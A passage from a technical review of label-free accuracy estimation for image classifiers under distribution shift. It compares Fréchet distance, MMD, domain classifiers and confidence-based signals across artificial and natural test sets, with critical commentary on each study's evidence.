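Fitting a conversion from distance to accuracy takes many labelled sets that share the classifier's classes but differ in distribution. Few real datasets qualify, so Deng and Zheng made their own from one "seed set" per task. The seed sets were MNIST's test images and COCO's validation images, which come from the same sources as the training images but do not overlap with them. Each new set took two steps:

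1. They kept the digit or object and replaced everything behind it with random patches from a COCO photograph, choosing a new photograph for each set. MNIST digits are easy to separate from their black background. For COCO they used the object outlines that annotators had drawn.
2. They picked three of six transformations at random (automatic contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and translation) and applied them with random strengths.

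Rotating and brightening a photograph of a dog and replacing its background doesn't change its label, so the old labels give the classifier's true accuracy on each new set. Deng and Zheng made 3,000 digit sets and 1,600 photograph sets. They used 2,000 of the digit sets and 1,000 of the photograph sets to fit the conversion, and the rest to check it.

### A correlation of −0.91

The classifier was usually less accurate on image sets with a larger Fréchet distance from the original training images. The Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.912 for digits and −0.908 for photographs.

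The features came from the penultimate layer of the classifier under test, so the distance is a model-feature statistic, and the result does not carry over to distances computed on pixels or on another network's features. *HistoFID* found that the Fréchet distance for the same comparison varied about thirty-fold depending on which of six networks supplied the features.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that performance estimates based only on the classifier under test become less reliable under shift, because the shift also biases the classifier's predictions. It adds evidence from a foundation model, a large pretrained network that performs better on unfamiliar images.

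The number of sets also makes the correlation look better supported than it is. All 3,000 digit sets contain the same seed digits, altered by the same recipe, so they are not independent tests. Datasets that other people collected for other purposes are a harder test.

### Five real test sets

Deng and Zheng used the artificial sets to fit two models that estimate accuracy. The first was a straight line, $\hat{a} = w_1\,\text{FD} + w_0$, where $\hat{a}$ is the estimated accuracy. The second was a small neural network whose inputs were the distance, the mean of every feature and a condensed version of the covariance matrix, which makes $1 + 2d$ numbers for $d$ features. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its penultimate layer, so the network had 4,097 inputs, but it was trained on only 1,000 photograph sets.

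They then estimated accuracy on two digit datasets, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and USPS (scanned handwriting), and on photographs of the 12 objects from Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet. They also tried a simple output-based signal, counting a prediction as correct if the classifier's confidence in it exceeded 0.7.

| Test set | True accuracy | Distance alone | Distance, means and covariances | Confidence above 0.7 |
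|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.46% | 26.28% | 27.52% | 10.09% |
| USPS | 64.08% | 50.14% | 64.11% | 43.60% |
| Pascal | 86.13% | 83.87% | 87.76% | 88.34% |
| Caltech | 93.40% | 79.77% | 89.39% | 93.28% |
| ImageNet | 88.83% | 83.19% | 91.82% | 90.17% |

Deng and Zheng summarise the errors as root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight than the mean absolute error does. Predictions from the distance alone had an RMSE of 9.87 points on digits and 8.62 on photographs, compared with 1.46 and 3.04 for the network.

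The network's digit estimates are impressive, but there are only two. The photograph result is weaker than it looks, because the three true accuracies lie within about 7 points of each other. Guessing their mean, 89.5%, for all three would have given an RMSE of 3.00, slightly better than the network's. That mean wouldn't be known in advance, but $R^2$ uses the same baseline, and it is −0.02 for the network and about −7 for the straight line.

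On the photographs, the distance alone also ranks the sets in the wrong order. The line's accuracy estimates fall as the distance grows, so Pascal must have been closest to the training data, followed by ImageNet and then Caltech. True accuracy was lowest on Pascal, higher on ImageNet and highest on Caltech. The Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy is therefore +1 on the three real photograph sets, compared with −0.91 on the artificial ones. Three sets would fall into this order by chance one time in six, so the result doesn't show that accuracy improves with distance, but it doesn't support the negative correlation either.

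The confidence threshold had the lowest RMSE on photographs, 1.49, but it was off by 18.11 points on digits. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the photograph error to 6.96. Deng and Zheng object that nobody can choose the best threshold without labels from the new data. ATC later addressed this problem.

### Caltech is far from COCO and easy

The line underestimated accuracy on Caltech by 13.6 points. Deng and Zheng explain that Caltech's pictures tend to show one prominent object against a simple background, which makes them easy to classify. The simple backgrounds also put Caltech far from the training data, because the classifier was trained on COCO, where backgrounds are much busier. The Fréchet distance doesn't distinguish changes that make the task easier from changes that make it harder, as in the Gaussian example where the two classes moved apart.

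The neural network did better on Caltech, although its estimate was still 4 points too low. Deng and Zheng suggest that some of the artificial sets may have combined simple backgrounds, a large distance and high accuracy, so the network learned to ignore the distance in such cases. If so, the improvement depends on which sets the meta-set happened to include.

They also altered the three photograph collections with operations not used in the meta-set, such as masking part of the picture, shearing it or changing its colour temperature. With the originals, this made nine sets. The line gave reasonable estimates for six of them, and the three failures were all versions of Caltech. The network had a smaller error than the line on all nine.

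One way around the Caltech problem is to measure how difficult the new images are for the model instead of how unusual they are. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2021) also had the classifier predict whether a picture had been turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The experimenter turns the pictures, so the correct answers are known without human labels. Across 500 artificial COCO sets, rotation accuracy and classification accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.883. A line fitted to these sets estimated 90.70% for Caltech, where this classifier's true accuracy was 92.61%. On USPS, however, the estimate was 53.10% and the true accuracy was 65.52%, nearly as large an error as with the Fréchet distance.

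*CAME* (2023) replaced rotation with a different second task, in which the network must recognise two altered copies of the same picture among many others. Its estimates were within 1 point on all five real datasets. The comparison with the earlier methods is not quite fair, because training on a different second task produces a different classifier. On USPS, for example, the *CAME* classifier scored 88.64%, while Deng and Zheng's scored 64.08%. The result also depends on the second task's weight in training. The reported error on CIFAR-10.1 was 0.49 points, but three other weights gave errors from 0.71 to 2.87 points. Applying either method to a model already in use also requires retraining it with the extra task.

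### More real sets, larger errors

Deng and Zheng's main assumption is that the transformations in the meta-set approximate real-world variation. This fails, for example, if the new images show entirely different classes, in which case the method still returns an accuracy, but a clearly wrong one. The same can happen if the new set contains only ambiguous or adversarial images. They propose adding such cases to the meta-set or using a separate detector to reject them. They also doubt that statistics of whole-image features are suitable for object detection and segmentation.

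Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations*, tested the assumption on 25 new real datasets. Twenty of them contain Flickr photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, one set for each year from 2001 to 2020. The other five contain digits cropped from pictures on Shutterstock, a stock-photo site, with a different colour option for each set. The team fitted the conversions on 800 artificial sets per task, following Deng and Zheng's approach, and also tested them on artificial sets made with transformations that the fitting sets did not contain. The errors are RMSEs in percentage points:

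| Statistic | 30 artificial CIFAR sets | 20 Flickr sets | 30 artificial digit sets | 5 Shutterstock sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 1.94 | 7.66 | 3.30 | 11.91 |
| Distance, means and covariances | 1.83 | 7.63 | 3.04 | 11.79 |
| Average confidence | 1.54 | 7.41 | 1.90 | 11.04 |

Errors were about four times as large on real sets as on artificial ones. Adding the means and covariances, which had helped a lot on the original five datasets, made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues' own method, which describes a set by its feature histograms, cluster centres and some of its most unusual images, reduced the errors only to 7.02 on Flickr and 9.52 on Shutterstock. They think the artificial test sets were easier because they still resembled the artificial sets used for fitting, even though the transformations were different.

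If that fully explained the problem, fitting the conversion on real sets should solve it. Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023) made this possible with *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, a collection of 180 datasets of the CIFAR-10 classes. They gathered 143 from image search engines and photo sites, using colours and the word "cartoon" as search terms, and generated the other 37 with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The Spearman correlation between Fréchet distance and accuracy was −0.81 on these 180 sets, weaker than the −0.93 on 188 sets of artificially corrupted images.

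A correlation of −0.81 is still strong, and it comes from far more varied data than the original five test sets, so the distance ranks sets of this kind fairly well. It is much less useful for estimating accuracy. Sun and colleagues fitted a line on 179 of the new sets, estimated the accuracy on the remaining one, and repeated this for every set. Averaged over 40 classifiers, the mean absolute error was 7.35 points, the highest of the ten methods they compared. The error was 6.64 for average thresholded confidence and 4.45 for the best method, which relies on how often different classifiers agree. Even on the corrupted sets, where the correlation was so high, estimates based on the Fréchet distance were off by 6.04 points on average.

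The errors were also uneven. The distance-based estimates were off by 12.55 points on the 12 generated sets that imitate high-quality photographs, compared with 3.83 points on the 12 generated cartoon sets. Sun and colleagues note that generated images often show large, distinct objects and are comparatively easy to recognise. This seems similar to the Caltech result, but they report only the size of the errors, not their direction, so we can't be certain that the estimates were too low.

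### Evaluators that transfer to new models

Deng and Zheng's conversion has to be fitted again for each new classifier because it uses that classifier's own features and accuracies. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) instead train one evaluator, MetaEvaluator, on many reference models and adapt it quickly to each new one. They test it on image classifiers and on language models that write database queries.

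MetaEvaluator builds its meta-set with a more elaborate method than pasting backgrounds. A vision-language model proposes edits to existing pictures, and an image generator carries them out. The edits change the lighting, the object's material, the camera, the background or the context, such as the weather. Another network then removes pictures that no longer match their label. This produced about 2.5 million labelled images at an estimated cost of $457.

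The evaluator describes each shift by three distances, computed on the internal activations of the model under test when these are accessible:

- a Fréchet term, for overall changes in the features;
- a Mahalanobis term, which measures distance relative to the normal spread of the features and so responds to rare, unusual examples;
- a sliced Wasserstein term, which projects the features onto many directions, compares the two sets along each and averages the results.

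Together these form the shift descriptor $\text{SD}$. The estimate is

$$\hat{a} = g_\theta(\text{SD}, c_m),$$

where $g_\theta$ is a small neural network shared by all models and $c_m$ is a "context vector" of 512 numbers that belongs to model $m$. The context vector lets the same descriptor lead to different estimates for different models.

Training alternates between two steps. The first keeps the shared network fixed and adjusts each reference model's context vector to fit that model's known accuracies on some of the labelled sets. The second keeps the context vectors fixed and adjusts the shared network to reduce the error on other labelled sets. For a new model, only the context vector needs fitting, but this still requires running the model on labelled sets from the meta-set. The method works without labels only for the images on which the model's accuracy is being predicted. Pham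 and colleagues report that adding a new model takes one to two minutes, compared with about three hours for two methods that retrain for each model.

On five image classifiers that were not among the reference models, MetaEvaluator's mean absolute error was 3.76 points, compared with 11.80 for Deng and Zheng's method and 17.49 for average thresholded confidence. Those baseline errors are much higher than in the original papers, which used other models and datasets, so the comparison is only meaningful within this benchmark. A simpler method used the same descriptor to find the labelled sets with the most similar shifts, then averaged the new model's accuracy on them. Its error was about 10 points, so the three distances alone don't explain the improvement. The context vector seems to matter a lot. When Pham and colleagues instead used a standard meta-learning method that adapts the whole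 network to each model, the error was 11.63 points, compared with 3.26 for MetaEvaluator in the same test.

The six existing image datasets they list do not include Caltech, so it remains unclear whether the new descriptor can handle a set that is both distant and easy. They did test the evaluator when its training material covered fewer of the cases it is later used on. The average error rose from 3.06 to 7.47 points when the reference models covered less than a quarter of the tested architectures instead of at least three quarters. Reducing the coverage of the meta-set to a quarter or less raised it from 3.06 to 6.84. The evaluator still did better than the other methods had in the main comparison, but it also depends on Deng and Zheng's assumption that the meta-set must resemble the real shifts.

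## ImageNet classifiers on naturally shifted photographs

Deng and Zheng fitted their conversion on artificial images and checked it on only five real datasets. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested the same step on a larger scale. They fitted conversions on artificially corrupted photographs, then estimated accuracy under natural shifts, which come from how people collected the images rather than from editing. They concluded that common distances such as the Fréchet distance and MMD "fail to induce reliable estimates of performance under distribution shift", although their numbers are less one-sided than that conclusion. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* cites this work when it says the link between distance and accuracy loss is often inconsistent.

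### Twelve networks and three kinds of shift

All 12 classifiers were trained on ImageNet. Five are ResNets of different depths, and three were trained with methods meant to make them resist corruptions (AugMix, DeepAugment and the two combined). The others include AlexNet and VGG-19, which were already old at the time.

The corrupted photographs came from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's validation images. Guillory and colleagues fitted their conversions on 11 of them (noise, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression) and held out the other eight, mostly blurs, for testing. The natural group had six sets:

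- three versions of ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to recreate ImageNet's own test set;
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which consists of video frames;
- ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition, which show familiar objects in drawings and other artwork.

They kept ImageNet-A separate, because its makers chose the photographs to defeat ImageNet classifiers.

For each network and statistic, the team fitted a straight line to predict the accuracy drop from the statistic. The distances used features from the penultimate layer of the network under test, so they are model-feature statistics. Several shifted sets contain only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the team compared those sets with validation images of the same classes. This keeps missing classes from inflating the distance, but an operator with unlabelled images may not know which classes are missing.

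Their MMD is simpler than the Gaussian-kernel version described earlier. With $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$, it is the distance between the two feature means:

$$\text{MMD}(S,T) = \Big\| \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\phi(x) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\phi(x) \Big\|.$$

MMD with a linear kernel is zero whenever the two sets have the same mean, even if they differ in other ways. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about MMD with a richer kernel.

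They also trained linear classifiers to separate old images from new ones and scored them by proxy A-distance and by AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random new image as more likely to be new than a random old image. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

### Average confidence and the difference of confidences

The competing signals came from the networks' outputs. The simplest is average confidence, the mean of the highest class probabilities, written $\text{AC}(T)$ for a set $T$. For a perfectly calibrated network, one that is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and so on for every level, average confidence equals accuracy and needs no conversion. Real networks tend to be overconfident, especially on shifted images. The difference of confidences,

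$$\text{DoC}(S,T) = \text{AC}(S) - \text{AC}(T),$$

removes the part of the overconfidence that is the same on both sets.

Suppose a network has 76% accuracy and 82% average confidence on the old images, and 62% average confidence on the new ones. Using average confidence as the estimate gives 62% accuracy on the new images. Subtracting the difference of confidences, 20 points, from the old accuracy gives 56%. Chuang and colleagues found this simple, unfitted estimate mostly too optimistic. If a line fitted on corruptions shows that accuracy falls by 1.3 points for every point of lost confidence, the estimate becomes 50%.

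### Good on corruptions, worse on natural shifts

The errors below are mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over the 12 networks, with every line fitted on the 11 corruptions:

| Method | Held-out corruptions | Six natural sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence, no fitting | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences, no fitting | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
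| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |
| Difference of average entropy | 4.5 | 7.5 | 52.4 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Domain classifier, AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| Domain classifier, proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |
| Rotation prediction | 9.3 | 11.5 | 66.5 |

The Fréchet distance and the difference of confidences both have an error of 3.9 points on held-out corruptions, so testing only on corruptions would give no reason to prefer either. On natural shifts, the error of the Fréchet distance almost triples, while that of the difference of confidences rises only to 5.0 points. Replacing the straight lines with small neural networks produced much the same pattern.

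The average of 5.0 covers very different sets. Average confidence alone was within 5 points of the true accuracy on the video frames and on the easiest version of ImageNet-V2. Sketch and Rendition were much harder. Using the difference of confidences roughly halved the error on these two sets, but the remaining error was still larger than that of average confidence on any of the other four. Nearly all the confidence-based estimates on natural shifts were too optimistic, and their errors tended to grow with the true loss, which makes them less useful as a safety check.

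Training on corruptions also weakens the method. The difference of confidences gave better predictions than average confidence for every network except the one trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. That network's accuracy fell by an average of 20 points on corruptions and 20 on natural shifts, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 37 and 25. If a network has learned to handle corruptions in particular, its accuracy loss on them is a poor predictor of its loss on other shifts.

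### Do the distances fail?

The Fréchet distance and MMD both carry useful information about accuracy loss on the natural sets, so it is too strong to say that they fail. Assuming no drop gives an error of 23.4 points, which MMD reduces by 56% and the Fréchet distance by 52%. Average confidence, which needs no fitting and no corrupted images, had an error of 9.2 points (8.7 in the supplement). Guillory and colleagues note that its confidence interval overlaps substantially with that of MMD, so the evidence that MMD is worse is weak. Even so, an operator would gain nothing from using MMD here.

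The domain classifiers failed to predict the drop in accuracy. Predictions based on their AUC were barely better than assuming no drop, and those based on the proxy A-distance were worse. On ImageNet-A, the proxy A-distance predictions were off by more than 100 percentage points on average, which is possible only if the fitted lines give accuracies below 0% or above 100%.

Fitting on corruptions may explain some of these errors. The supplement reports additional runs, including some with lines fitted on the six natural sets and tested on corruptions. In the table, each range covers the two groups of corruptions:

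| Statistic | Fitted on corruptions, tested on natural sets | Fitted on natural sets, tested on corruptions | Fitted on one group of corruptions, tested on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 11.3–12.6 | 4.5–5.6 | 3.8–4.4 |
| MMD | 10.4–11.1 | 6.0–8.3 | 4.9–5.2 |
| Domain classifier, AUC | 13.3–20.7 | 11.8–14.5 | 4.2–5.6 |
| Domain classifier, proxy A-distance | 26.1–33.5 | 13.4–16.3 | 5.2–7.0 |
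| Difference of confidences | 5.0–6.6 | 7.0–9.6 | 3.2–3.9 |

When the lines are fitted on natural sets, the Fréchet distance has the smallest error on both groups of corruptions, and the difference of confidences does about as well as unfitted average confidence. The main text doesn't discuss this reversal, although it considerably complicates the headline result.

The Fréchet distance may have done badly on natural shifts mostly because natural sets at similar distances lose quite different amounts of accuracy. A line fitted on the natural sets predicts the losses from corruption almost as well as a line fitted on other corruptions, so the two lines must lie close together over the range of distances that corruptions produce. If the natural sets fall in that range too, fitting the line on them instead of on corruptions would have reduced the errors only a little, and most of the error would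 come from scatter around the line.

When Guillory and colleagues plotted the natural sets for all 12 networks together, the domain-classifier measures had the second-highest correlations with the accuracy drop, behind only the confidence-based signals. Yet their predictions were the worst. The plots use a line fitted using the natural accuracies, while the predictions relied on lines fitted only to corruptions. Much of these measures' failure therefore comes from the fitting, and Guillory and colleagues say that the prediction lines overfitted to the synthetic shifts.

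In the same plots, the Fréchet distance and MMD look almost uninformative when all the networks and test sets are pooled, but the correlations are much higher for a single ResNet-18. Distances from different networks aren't comparable. The experiment fitted a separate conversion for each network, so a low pooled correlation isn't evidence against those conversions.

The experiment did not test how well a line fitted on some natural photographs works on others, because each run used all six natural sets together, either for fitting or for testing. With only six sets, three of them versions of ImageNet-V2, the result would have been unreliable anyway. *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* later filled part of the gap. It reported an error for the Fréchet distance less than a point larger than for average thresholded confidence, a much smaller difference than the one between distances and confidences on ImageNet.

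### ImageNet-A, a set chosen for its errors

The photographs in ImageNet-A are unedited, but they were chosen using a classifier's predictions. The 12 networks lost an average of 87 points of accuracy on them. Even the most accurate method for predicting this loss, the difference of confidences, had an error of 38.9 points, and average confidence was off by 47.6.

The lines based on the Fréchet distance predicted a drop of only about 15 points, an error of 71.3 points. Such an error would be expected if the images were selected for being misclassified but the network's features for them are fairly ordinary. A distance between whole sets would then have little difference to measure.

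Fitting on natural sets reduced the error of the difference of confidences to 29.3 points, which is still too large, while the Fréchet distance was still off by 69.1 points and MMD by 72.4. None of these estimates would be safe to use on a review queue that receives only the pictures another classifier found difficult, though a camera in ordinary use doesn't select pictures this way.

### Later comparisons on natural and subpopulation shifts

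Three years later, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, compared the Fréchet distance with other signals on 11 datasets and three networks. To compute their own signal, GdScore, they first label each new image with the network's prediction if its confidence exceeds 0.5, and with a random class otherwise. They then calculate how strongly one training step on these provisional labels would change the network's last layer. They expect a larger change when the network performs poorly on the new images.

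The table gives $R^2$ between each signal and the true error, averaged over the three networks:

| Test sets | Fréchet distance | Average confidence | GdScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions, four datasets | 0.85–0.87 | 0.73–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Subpopulation shifts, four datasets | 0.82–0.92 | 0.78–0.91 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Office-31 (natural) | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Office-Home (natural) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
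| Camelyon17 (natural) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In a subpopulation shift, the new images show unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes. The Fréchet distance seems to predict accuracy well under this shift, but Xie and colleagues built their test sets for it from ImageNet-C, so the images are also corrupted, at varying severities. The high $R^2$ may be due more to the corruption than to the unfamiliar varieties.

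The results on naturally shifted images range from almost no relation to a nearly perfect one, and they are based on very few points. For Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope slides, the only reported rank correlations are 0.5 and 1, as expected with three test sets. Almost any three points that happen to fall in order will give a high $R^2$.

Office-31 has the same three sources as Chuang and colleagues' object pairs. Xie and colleagues trained a network on each source and tested it on the other two, which makes six pairs, and the reported rank correlations are consistent with that number. Each $R^2$ therefore apparently pools networks with different training data and hence different feature scales. Guillory and colleagues' plots show that the Fréchet distance predicts less well when networks are pooled. The $R^2$ of 0.07 is thus poor evidence about how the distance would do for one fixed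 network, although it is a good reason not to use a single conversion for several networks. Office-Home, with twelve pairs, has the same problem.

Like the distance, other measures did worse on natural shifts. The dispersion score, which measures how well the classes separate in feature space, had an $R^2$ of at least 0.94 on corruptions but only 0.43 on Office-Home. Even GdScore's $R^2$ dropped to 0.61 on Office-31.

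*MANO* (2024) tests the same three networks on more natural shifts, where the Fréchet distance looks better. On PACS, which mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, its $R^2$ was 0.55, compared with 0.44 for average confidence. On the larger DomainNet collection the two were nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.67. Average confidence does poorly on PACS, with an $R^2$ of only 0.07 for ResNet-50, because the networks are badly calibrated there. So the advantage of confidence over distance that Guillory and colleagues found on ImageNet doesn't hold on every natural shift. *MANO*'s own method, which adjusts how it processes the network's outputs when they are very uncertain, reached 0.89 on PACS and 0.90 on DomainNet.

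All these $R^2$ values measure how well a line fits the sets it was fitted on. They don't measure whether a line fitted on corrupted images would also predict accuracy on natural photographs, which was the hard part of the 2021 experiment.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* returned to that question for ImageNet, fitting lines on ImageNet-C and plotting six real datasets against them. For a DenseNet classifier, the difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence both strayed from the line on ImageNet-Sketch and on ObjectNet, a collection designed to remove common biases in how objects are photographed. The nuclear norm stayed close. It is computed from the matrix $P$ that holds the predicted probabilities of $n$ images for $k$ classes:

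$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}},$$

where $\|P\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $P$. The score is high if the predictions are both confident and spread over the classes. Take 100 classes and a network that is completely certain about every picture. If its predictions are spread evenly over the classes, the score is 1. If it calls every picture a dog, the score is 0.1, although average confidence is 100% in both cases.

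A low nuclear norm is a misleading sign of poor accuracy if the new pictures really are mostly of one class, such as dogs. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, while average confidence and the difference of confidences remained closely related to accuracy.

### Natural shifts in 2026

Methods for estimating accuracy without labels have improved since 2021, but none works best in every case. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) still calls estimating performance on unlabelled data an open problem.

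*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* gives a recent picture. Its method, FRAP, asks a foundation model for a second opinion, using either CLIP or SigLIP, two networks that match images with text. It works in four steps:

1. The foundation model's class probabilities are nearly flat, so FRAP sharpens them until they resemble those of the classifier under test as closely as possible across the new images.
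2. For each image it averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. It scores the image by how well the classifier's own probabilities agree with this average.
4. As in average thresholded confidence (ATC), a threshold turns the scores into an estimated error rate.

The comparison covers 18 groups of test sets, with these mean absolute errors in percentage points:

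| Method | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, corrupted | Average of all 18 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 5.81 | 8.14 | 12.30 |
| Difference of confidences | 6.28 | 8.96 | 12.70 |
| ATC with entropy | 1.48 | 4.07 | 8.48 |
| COTT | 1.91 | 2.14 | 6.72 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 2.16 | 4.76 | 6.53 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 1.15 | 3.74 | 7.32 |

COTT measures how far the predicted probabilities are from a reference distribution of labels and then applies a threshold. In this comparison, the difference of confidences no longer has any advantage over average confidence. Errors of 1 to 2 points on natural ImageNet shifts are well below the 5.0 points of 2021, but the example given for these shifts is ImageNet-V2, which is much closer to ImageNet than sketches are. Other natural shifts remain difficult. On one set of unfamiliar varieties of living things, FRAP with CLIP was off by 5.37 points,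 COTT by 7.75 and average confidence by 22.11.

FRAP's error depends on which foundation model it uses, and there is no established way to choose one without labels. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, FRAP was off by 2.14 points with CLIP and 7.54 with SigLIP. When the team replaced the foundation model's predictions with random probabilities, the average error was 8.10 points, still slightly below ATC's. Much of FRAP's performance therefore seems to come from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold.

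None of the methods in this comparison is a Fréchet distance or an MMD between image features. Pham and colleagues did include one, Deng and Zheng's distance-based method, and their results reversed the 2021 ranking. The difference of confidences was off by 16.55 points, nearly 5 more than the distance-based method. The benchmark relies heavily on generated images, so this doesn't overturn the ImageNet result, but it makes it hard to claim that confidence always predicts accuracy better than distance.

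## Classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs

Natural shifts supply few test sets, and it is often unclear what exactly has changed in them. Corruption benchmarks supply dozens of sets with known changes. The best-known one is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. In the standard version, as *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes it, software applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities:

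- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise);
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom);
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness);
- digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five severities, which makes 75 sets of 50,000 photographs each. Many experiments add speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, for a total of 19 types and 95 sets. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to smaller photographs, with 10,000 in each set.

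*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that corruptions change the images but not the task. These conditions are therefore fairly favourable for a shift statistic.

### Fitting on six corruptions, testing on thirteen

An engineer who fits a conversion on noise and blur will eventually meet a different fault. Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, tested how well a conversion works on such a fault. Their example is an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures deteriorate because of dirt on the lens, a focus failure or a change of season. They wanted an alarm only when the deterioration affects the classifier's accuracy.

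They used ResNet-50 networks, some trained to recognise 46 kinds of food and others trained on ImageNet. The food experiment had four steps:

1. They divided the test photographs into three parts of about 1,530 and left the first part unaltered as the reference set.
2. They picked 6 of the 19 corruption types at random and applied them to the second part at every severity, which gave 30 labelled sets.
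3. On these sets they trained a small neural network to convert a label-free score into the classifier's error rate.
4. They applied the other 13 types to the third part, which gave 65 sets, and compared the estimated error rates with the true ones.

They repeated this 20 times with different random choices of the six types. The ImageNet experiment followed the same plan with more photographs.

One of the scores was the proxy A-distance. Most of the others come from research on detecting individual unusual images, so Techapanurak and Okatani averaged them over each set. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network ten times on each image, randomly switching off about half of the inputs to the last layer each time, and averages the highest class probabilities. The cosine method replaces the last layer with one that compares the direction of an image's features with a learned direction for each class.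 The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and measures how far an image lies from the distribution of its predicted class.

The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimates in percentage points. "Pretrained" means that the network had learned ImageNet before learning food.

| Score | Food, trained from scratch | Food, pretrained | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
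| Average confidence | 15.8 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 15.3 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Cosine method | 6.6 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 15.3 | 15.6 | 15.1 |
| Proxy A-distance | 16.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 |

For the pretrained food classifiers and for ImageNet, the proxy A-distance had about three times the error of Monte Carlo dropout. These errors had standard deviations of only about 1 point across the 20 random splits, so an unlucky choice of corruptions doesn't explain the gap. Guillory and colleagues got a much smaller error, 5.2 points, with the same distance on held-out ImageNet corruptions, but they fitted their lines on 11 corruption types instead of six.

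Techapanurak and Okatani say the proxy A-distance and the Mahalanobis detector failed because they respond to any change in the inputs, not only to changes that lower accuracy. The Mahalanobis detector can flag an image as an anomaly even though the network classifies it correctly. The ceiling of the proxy A-distance may also have contributed. The comparison does not include a constant guess as a baseline, so it's hard to tell whether the proxy A-distance was a weak predictor or useless.

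The advantage of confidence depended on how the network was trained. For food classifiers trained from scratch, Monte Carlo dropout was off by 15.3 points and the proxy A-distance by 16.3, a difference well within the variation between splits. These classifiers were nearly as accurate on clean photographs as the pretrained ones (84.0% against 87.5% for the dropout networks), so it would have been hard to predict from their clean accuracy that their confidence would be so uninformative. Only the cosine method did well in all three cases, but it requires changing the network's last layer before training.

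Techapanurak and Okatani then tried the conversion on a natural shift. They trained networks on the online-shop photographs in Office-31, fitted conversions on corrupted versions of those photographs, and estimated the networks' error on groups of 50 pictures from a webcam and a better camera. For pretrained networks, the estimates from the proxy A-distance were off by 16.8 points, those from Monte Carlo dropout by 9.3 and those from the cosine method by 8.5. The Mahalanobis detector's estimates were the closest, off by 7.9 points, but Techapanurak and Okatani consider this a coincidence because the detector's scores for the corrupted sets were widely scattered around the fitted curve.

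When the groups grew from 30 pictures to 100, the prediction error of the proxy A-distance rose from 13.9 points to 18.7 for pretrained networks but fell from 13.1 to 8.6 for networks trained from scratch. A likely reason is that a classifier separates two sets better when it has more pictures to learn from, so larger groups give larger distances and therefore higher estimates of the networks' error. Higher estimates were closer to the truth for the networks trained from scratch, which were wrong on more than 90% of the camera pictures, and further from it for the pretrained networks, which were wrong on only about a quarter. If this is right, a conversion from distance to estimated error fitted on sets of one size doesn't apply to sets of another.

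### Nearly equal distances, different accuracies

The proxy A-distance is an unusually blunt measure of shift. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) examined two others, the Fréchet distance and MMD, on CIFAR-10-C in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. Some of these researchers later proposed GdScore, the gradient-based signal described in the previous section.

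They computed both distances on the features of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Two corrupted sets had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04, a difference of 0.3%, but the network's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. Similarly, two sets with MMD values of 87.63 and 88.35 had accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%. Any smooth function that converts distance to accuracy gives almost the same estimate for both sets in a pair, so its estimate for one of them must be off by at least about 7 points for the Fréchet distance and 9 for MMD.

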